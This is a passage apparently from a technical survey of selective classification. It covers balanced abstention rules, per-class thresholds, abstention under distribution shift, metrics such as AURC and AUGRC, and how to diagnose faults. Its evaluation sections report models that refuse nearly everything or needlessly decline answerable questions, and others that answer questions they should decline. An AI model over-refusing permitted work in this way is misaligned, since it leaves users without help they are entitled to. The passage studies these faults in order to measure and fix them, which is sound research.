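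Suppose the system answers 760 of the 950 common cases and 40 of the 50 rare ones, with an error rate of 20% in each class. Then $\alpha$ is 1.52 for the common class and 0.08 for the rare one. The last column below gives the left side of the rule. A negative value means answering lowers the balanced error.

| Probability of the rare class | Most probable label and its confidence | Label under the balanced rule | Net cost of answering |
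|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | common, 0.99 | common | −0.03 |
| 0.05 | common, 0.95 | either | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | common, 0.80 | rare | −0.08 |
| 0.80 | rare, 0.80 | rare | −1.89 |

Chow's rule would abstain on the last two inputs before the others. The balanced rule abstains on the second, where the ordinary model is 95% confident, because answering "common" would be a serious mistake if the case is rare, and answering "rare" would very probably be wrong.

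Training on a class-balanced loss and then applying Chow's rule doesn't give the optimal rule either, because the balanced loss weights each group by its share of all inputs, while the optimal weights depend on its share of the inputs the model answers.

### Applying the balanced rule to a trained model

The developer starts with a model trained on ordinary cross-entropy and searches for $\alpha$ and $\mu$ on held-out data:

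1. Fix a value of $\mu$ for each group and guess the values of $\alpha$.
2. Apply the rule to the held-out cases, and count how many from each group the system answers.
3. Reset $\alpha$ to match those counts, and go back to step 2. The researchers did this 10 times.
4. Repeat the process for other values of $\mu$, and keep the combination with the lowest balanced error.

With two groups and a target abstention rate, only the difference between the two values of $\mu$ needs tuning, and the researchers tried just three values for that difference. A second version aims for a low error in the worst group by repeating the search, each time giving more weight to the group with the higher error rate.

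They tested both on long-tailed image collections, in which a few classes have many training images and most have few. They called classes with 20 training images or fewer "tail" classes and the rest "head" classes, and compared the two groups' error rates. The table gives the balanced error, in percent, averaged over abstention rates.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
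| Chow's rule, ordinary training | 50.9 | 40.9 | 13.1 |
| Chow's rule, class-balanced training | 35.9 | 21.3 | 11.1 |
| Chow's rule, DRO training | 32.5 | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Balanced rule, ordinary training | 29.2 | 20.5 | 10.8 |
| Worst-group rule, ordinary training | 28.7 | 19.8 | 10.8 |

The new rules improved greatly on Chow's rule with the same model. On ImageNet and iNaturalist they performed about as well as DRO training, so their main advantage there is that they need no retraining. Chow's rule still had the lowest ordinary error, as the theory predicts.

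The results may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because Narasimhan and colleagues had more rare cases for tuning than most developers would. They took their held-out images from test sets with equal numbers of images from every class, then weighted the images to imitate the long-tailed mix. A random sample of 2,000 images from their CIFAR-100 mix, in which tail classes make up 3%, would contain only about 60 tail images.

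Tuning on few cases also risks overfitting. On CIFAR-100, replacing the repeated counting with an exhaustive search lowered the balanced error from 28.2% to 26.4% on the tuning data, but only from 29.1% to 28.4% on test data, an improvement within the margin of error.

### Separate thresholds and the data they need

A simpler remedy is to give each predicted label its own threshold. When there are two labels and each forms its own group, the optimal rule has exactly this form. In the example above with an abstention cost of 0.1, the system should answer "common" when the probability of the common class is above about 0.98, and "rare" when the probability of the rare class is above about 0.14.

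With more labels, separate thresholds aren't optimal, because they don't account for how the remaining probability is divided among the groups. Narasimhan and colleagues didn't test them, so it is unclear how much worse these thresholds perform in practice. They are easy to explain and adjust, and may be good enough for a handful of classes.

Thresholds for groups such as men and women also require knowing each input's group when the decision is made, whereas the predicted label is always known. Jones and colleagues assume that the group is unknown in use, so their remedy changes the training.

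Every separate threshold needs its own held-out cases. With 50 rare cases, a measured coverage of 30% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. But to certify an error rate of 2% on rare cases at 99.9% confidence, the developer needs about 460 accepted rare cases with no errors. At 30% coverage, that requires more than 1,500 labelled rare cases, and a random sample would need about 31,000 inputs to include that many.

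The developer can collect rare cases on purpose instead of labelling a sample that large, but this only works for measuring accuracy and coverage on inputs that truly belong to the rare class. The error rate among answers that *name* the rare class also depends on how many common cases the model mistakes for rare ones, so measuring it requires a sample with the natural mix of classes.

If there are many rare classes, the usual compromise is to pool them, as Narasimhan and colleagues did with their tail classes. Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but one class in the pool can still lose most of its coverage without anyone noticing.

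### When unfamiliar inputs arrive

All of these thresholds assume that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule for a stream that also contains inputs from a different source. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of withholding a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of answering an unfamiliar one. With $p$ as the model's chance of being right if the input is familiar, the system should abstain when

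$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})(1-p)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}.$$

The ratio compares how common such an input is in the unfamiliar source with how common it is in the familiar one. The higher the ratio, the more confident the model must be for the system to answer. With $c_{\text{in}}=0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.3$, the system should answer when $p$ is at least 0.83 if the ratio is 0, and at least 0.93 if the ratio is 0.2. Above a ratio of 1/3, it should abstain however confident the model is.

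A fixed threshold on the softmax response can't do this. Suppose the input to a digit classifier is a letter B with probability 0.90, an 8 with probability 0.099 and a 3 with probability 0.001. Among digits alone, "8" has a probability of 0.99, so the classifier would assign near-certainty to an answer that is wrong about nine times out of ten. The paper proves that any fixed threshold leads to suboptimal decisions in some cases.

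In practice, the developer has to estimate the ratio. One of the paper's methods uses only familiar data and combines the model's confidence with any existing score for unfamiliarity. The other also learns from a sample that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The researchers report that both were competitive with earlier methods on image data. The right penalties depend partly on how many unfamiliar inputs will arrive, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

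### When familiar things look different

Under covariate shift, the labels stay the same but the inputs look different, as when a model trained on photographs of cats has to recognize drawings of them. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat selection in this setting as a statistical test of whether the model's answer is right. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is the ratio

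$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

where $p_c$ is the density of inputs that the model gets right and $p_w$ the density of those it gets wrong. For any given share of right answers withheld, ranking by this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones.

These densities are unknown, so Heng and Soh approximate the ratio with distances. They run the model on labelled training examples and separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong. A new input scores higher if its internal features are closer to those of the first group than to those of the second. They then add this score to the gap between the model's two highest raw outputs. The table gives the error rate in percent, averaged over coverage levels, for the version that uses nearest neighbours.

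| Model and test data | Softmax response | Gap between raw outputs | Gap plus distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet and six shifted variants | 8.43 | 5.67 | 5.01 |
| EVA, ImageNet and three shifted variants | 5.43 | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| DistilBERT, shifted Amazon reviews | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

Most of the improvement on images came from the gap between raw outputs, which needs no extra data. The distances helped CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but made little difference to the other models. A version that assumes normally distributed features did slightly better on EVA (3.86) and, when combined with the softmax response, on the reviews (13.6).

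For CLIP, the distances reduced the error on ordinary ImageNet from 4.83% to 3.98%, and they helped no more than this on any of the shifted variants. The method therefore seems to improve the ranking in general, and it may help less with kinds of mistakes that the model didn't make on the training examples.

The distances also need a fair number of labelled examples. On ordinary ImageNet with CLIP, about one labelled image per class gave an average error of 4.81%, hardly better than the gap alone. Ten times as many images reduced the error to 4.58%, and the full training set reduced it to 3.98%.

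Even with a better ranking, the developer still has to set the threshold. If the task is to keep errors under 2%, the old guarantee no longer applies, and the developer has to label recent cases and repeat the procedure for setting the threshold.

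## Judging whether the model abstains when it should

A model with a carefully set threshold can still do worse than a rule that ignores the input. The most basic test therefore checks the model's decisions against the correct ones and compares its score with the scores of two constant policies, always acting and always abstaining.

### The act-or-withhold table

Suppose a tool-using model receives 1,000 requests and should abstain on 100 of them. It abstains on 80 of those 100, but also on 90 of the 900 requests where it should act.

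| | Should act | Should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Model acts | 810 | 20 |
| Model withholds | 90 | 80 |

The model makes the right decision on 890 requests, or 89%, while always acting would be right on 90%. The comparison changes if a wrong action counts five times as much as a missed one.

| Policy | Right decisions | Wrong actions | Missed actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 90% | 100 | 0 | 500 |
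| Always abstain | 10% | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Model | 89% | 20 | 90 | 190 |

The factor of five doesn't have to be exact. If a wrong action is $r$ times as bad as a missed one, the model's total penalty is $20r+90$, which is lower than either constant policy's for any $r$ between about 1.1 and 40. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that inspect power lines for defects, recommends a similar calculation for comparing two models. The calculation finds the penalty ratio at which the models' ranking reverses, and is repeated for a range of abstention penalties and defect rates.

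The table doesn't show whether the model took the right action on the 810 requests where it should act. In question answering, the developer has to split that cell into right and wrong answers. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a right answer or a justified refusal a value of 1, a needless refusal −2, and an error a negative value that depends on the question. To set the penalty for errors, they had language models look at four questions at a time and pick the one where a failure would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. Half of the 15,000 questions call for a refusal. The table below gives results for three models, calculated from the accuracies and answer rates in the paper.

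| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 60.8% | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Answerable: wrong | 25.1% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Answerable: declined | 14.1% | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Should decline: declined | 79.6% | 62.4% | 91.9% |
| Should decline: answered | 20.4% | 37.6% | 8.1% |
| Overall score (0 to 1) | 0.735 | 0.730 | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 but had a slightly lower overall score, because it also answered more of the questions it should have declined. Letting models reason before answering had a similar effect. In the four models that Lei and colleagues tested this way, accuracy on answerable questions rose by 7 to 18 percentage points, while justified refusals fell by 9 to 24 points.

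The ranking of the models also depends on the share of questions they should refuse. If that share were only 10%, and every error carried the same penalty, GPT-5.6 Sol would have a higher average value than Gemini 3.6 Flash unless the penalty were more than about five times the value of a right answer. When the models should refuse half of the questions, Gemini is ahead once the penalty reaches about 0.7 times that value. Developers should therefore reweight the rows to match the requests they expect in use.

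### Scoring the whole risk-coverage curve

An act-or-withhold table describes one threshold. To compare models across all thresholds, researchers usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Sort the $N$ test inputs from most to least confident, and let $R_k$ be the error rate among the first $k$. Then

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k,$$

and lower is better. If several inputs have the same score, their order in the file can change the result, so *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected risk over random orderings of the tied inputs.

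*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. An error at rank $t$ adds $1/k$ to every $R_k$ from $k=t$ onward. With 10,000 inputs, an error on the most confident answer therefore counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

Their alternative, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of errors among the first $k$ inputs by all $N$ inputs instead of by $k$. An error at rank $t$ adds $(N-t+1)/N^2$ to the area, so an error on the most confident input counts only about twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

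The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose two cheque readers each misread three of ten characters. Reader A is wrong on its most confident answer and its two least confident ones. Reader B is wrong on its fifth, sixth and eighth most confident answers.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.183 |
| AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% |
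| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Reader B has the better AURC, but reader A has the better AUGRC. Reader A's one confident error raises its selective risk at every low coverage level, and AURC gives low and high coverage levels equal weight.

AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy and ranking. If $a$ is the accuracy when the model answers everything, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, then on a large test set

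$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

Improving either accuracy or ranking while the other stays the same always improves AUGRC, but not always AURC. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the abstain output of Deep Gamblers with a score based on switching off random units. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but worse AURC. The worse AURC came from a few of its 446 errors, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Across 13 confidence scores and six data sets, using AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three scores on five of the data sets.

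### When a single threshold is the better test

AUGRC is the better general measure, but it averages over coverage levels that an application may never use. If the developer knows the abstention cost $c$, the total cost at the chosen threshold is more informative. In the example above, reader A does best by answering eight characters, with one error and two abstentions, for a total cost of $1+2c$. Reader B does best by answering four, with no errors and six abstentions, for a total cost of $6c$. Reader B therefore has the lower total cost only when $c$ is below 0.25.

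Risk-coverage curves cross in real tests too. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compared ordinary training with training that weights examples by cost. On one of its five data sets, the weighted version had higher cost-weighted error below about 50% coverage and lower cost-weighted error above about 70%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) found that a policy can have a better area under the curve because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet do worse at the 80% coverage the application uses.

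The developer often knows only a range for the costs. For ordinary two-class classifiers, *Partial VOROS* (2025) resets the threshold at each cost ratio in the range and averages the resulting costs. The same approach should work for a range of abstention costs. A developer who supplies a model to many users can instead publish its errors for each class at several thresholds, so that users can apply their own costs. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) reports errors this way.

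### Classifier, ranking or threshold

A high total cost can come from a poor classifier, a confidence score that ranks answers badly, or a badly placed threshold. The developer can measure each one's contribution by replacing them one at a time with an ideal version and seeing how much the cost falls.

| System | Answers | Errors | Abstentions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 950 | 70 | 50 | 80 |
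| Same ranking, best threshold | 850 | 30 | 150 | 60 |
| Same classifier, perfect ranking | 900 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Perfect classifier | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking accounts for 40 of the 80, and the threshold and the classifier for 20 each, so a better confidence score would help most.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use the perfect ranking as their standard. With accuracy $a$ on all inputs, a system that ranks every right answer above every wrong one makes no errors up to a coverage of $a$. At a higher coverage $\phi$, its accuracy is $a/\phi$. At 95% coverage, the classifier in the table could thus be right on at most 94.7% of its answers. The shortfall from this ideal is the selective classification gap. Rabanser and Papernot attribute it to five sources:

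- Label noise: the input doesn't determine the label.
- Limits of the classifier: it makes mistakes that a more capable model would avoid.
- Ranking errors: the confidence score puts some likely mistakes above some likely successes.
- Sampling noise: the test set is small.
- Practical problems: for example, training stopped too early or the inputs have changed.

This list is more useful for diagnosis than for calculation. The sources overlap, since a better classifier often ranks its answers better too. The paper's formula for the second source is also flawed. In a two-class problem where the label is certainly 0, it gives the largest possible error to a classifier that correctly predicts 0.

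Because of label noise, no score could recover all of the 40 that the table attributes to ranking. If a smeared character is a 4 with probability 0.6, even the best score can't show whether "4" is right in that instance. Collecting several human labels per input gives a rough estimate of how common such cases are.

The developer can test whether the ranking could improve by training a second model on held-out data to predict the first model's errors. If the second model's predictions separate right answers from wrong ones better than the original confidence score does, that score lacks some information about which answers are wrong. Rabanser and Papernot found that averaging five networks reduced the gap most on CIFAR-100.

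Recalibration usually doesn't improve ranking. Any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the accuracy at each coverage level unchanged. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, can change the order when there are three or more labels. For example, an input with raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 has higher confidence than one with 0, −0.1 and −3 at a temperature of 1 (0.58 against 0.51), but lower confidence at a temperature of 3 (0.41 against 0.43). Such reversals are rare, and on CIFAR-100 temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the gap. Calibration methods that sort scores into a few bins can make the ranking worse, because inputs in the same bin get the same score and the choice among them is then random.

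Recalibration can still correct the threshold if the developer sets it by Chow's rule, but small deviations in coverage don't need correcting. If the developer chooses a threshold for 80% coverage on 400 held-out cases, sampling alone gives the actual coverage a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

### Common faults

The next table lists five faults, each with a test that can distinguish it from the others.

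| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on everything | few withhold examples, or no penalty for wrong actions | sample many replies to requests it should decline, and see whether it ever abstains | add withhold examples, or fine-tune on abstentions before using a ternary reward |
| Refuses nearly everything | stock refusals in the training data, or too high a penalty for errors | rerun requests that it handled correctly before training | filter the refusals, or lower the penalty and raise it gradually |
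| Refuses rare classes | a single threshold for all classes | measure coverage and errors for each class | set separate thresholds or use the balanced rule, and collect more rare cases |
| Declines correctly, but for the wrong reason | the withhold examples share an irrelevant feature | change that feature without changing the right decision | train on matched pairs from varied sources |
| Fails on a new data set | different inputs, or a different share that call for abstaining | measure ranking and calibration separately on new labelled cases | reset the threshold if the ranking still works, and otherwise retrain |

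The fourth fault, relying on an irrelevant feature, is the easiest to miss because the model's decisions look right on any test set where that feature still predicts the correct decision. Suppose every training request that called for a refusal was short. The model may then decline a short request that it could handle and act on a long one that it should decline. Matched pairs like those used in training expose this fault if a pair counts as correct only when the model gets both requests right. A model that always acts or always abstains scores 50% on the individual requests but 0% on the pairs.

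A new data set can worsen the ranking, the calibration or both. On NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' selector mainly had a calibration problem, which new labels and a new threshold would address. If the new data contain unfamiliar inputs, the test set should include some. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to such mixed test sets, with separate thresholds for confidence and unfamiliarity. Its measure uses the best possible pair of thresholds, so the result is never worse than ordinary AURC. A system with thresholds fixed in advance will probably do worse than the measure indicates.

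Pugnana and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons for measuring mainly accuracy on the answered inputs. Their benchmark also tests whether each method reaches its target coverage, which classes it abstains on, and how it handles unfamiliar inputs. No method was best on every criterion.

### When the grading is wrong

Grading errors can look like faults in the model. Suppose a model answers 800 questions and gets 40 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If the grader also rejects a tenth of the right answers, perhaps because they write a name differently, it reports 116 errors, or 14.5%. A developer who has to keep errors under 10% would then raise the threshold, although the model already meets the limit. The model may also have been rightly confident in some of the rejected answers, and these worsen AURC the most.

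Checking a random sample of the rejected answers can reveal the problem, which also affected Terven and colleagues' results. If reviewers check 60 of the 116 and find that 39 were right, the developer can estimate that 75 of the 116 were right and 41, give or take 10, were real errors. Checking a sample of the accepted answers as well would show how many errors the grader missed.

If the test program counts unreadable output as an abstention, it overstates how often the model abstains. A model that tries to call a tool on every request, but garbles a tenth of its calls, would appear to decline 10% of the requests it should decline. If it garbled every call, it would score 100% on those requests, as happened with Phi-4-mini on BFCL's irrelevance cases. The act-or-withhold table should therefore have a third row for unreadable output, and the developer should count it as a failure.

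Even readable refusals can be hard to identify. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't" will miss a reply that asks for a missing date, and will wrongly count as a refusal one that apologizes and then answers. Lei and colleagues combined phrase matching with a language model's judgment, and counted necessary requests for clarification and corrections of false premises as refusals. For a tool-using model, the developer should record requests for clarification separately from refusals, as *When2Call* does.
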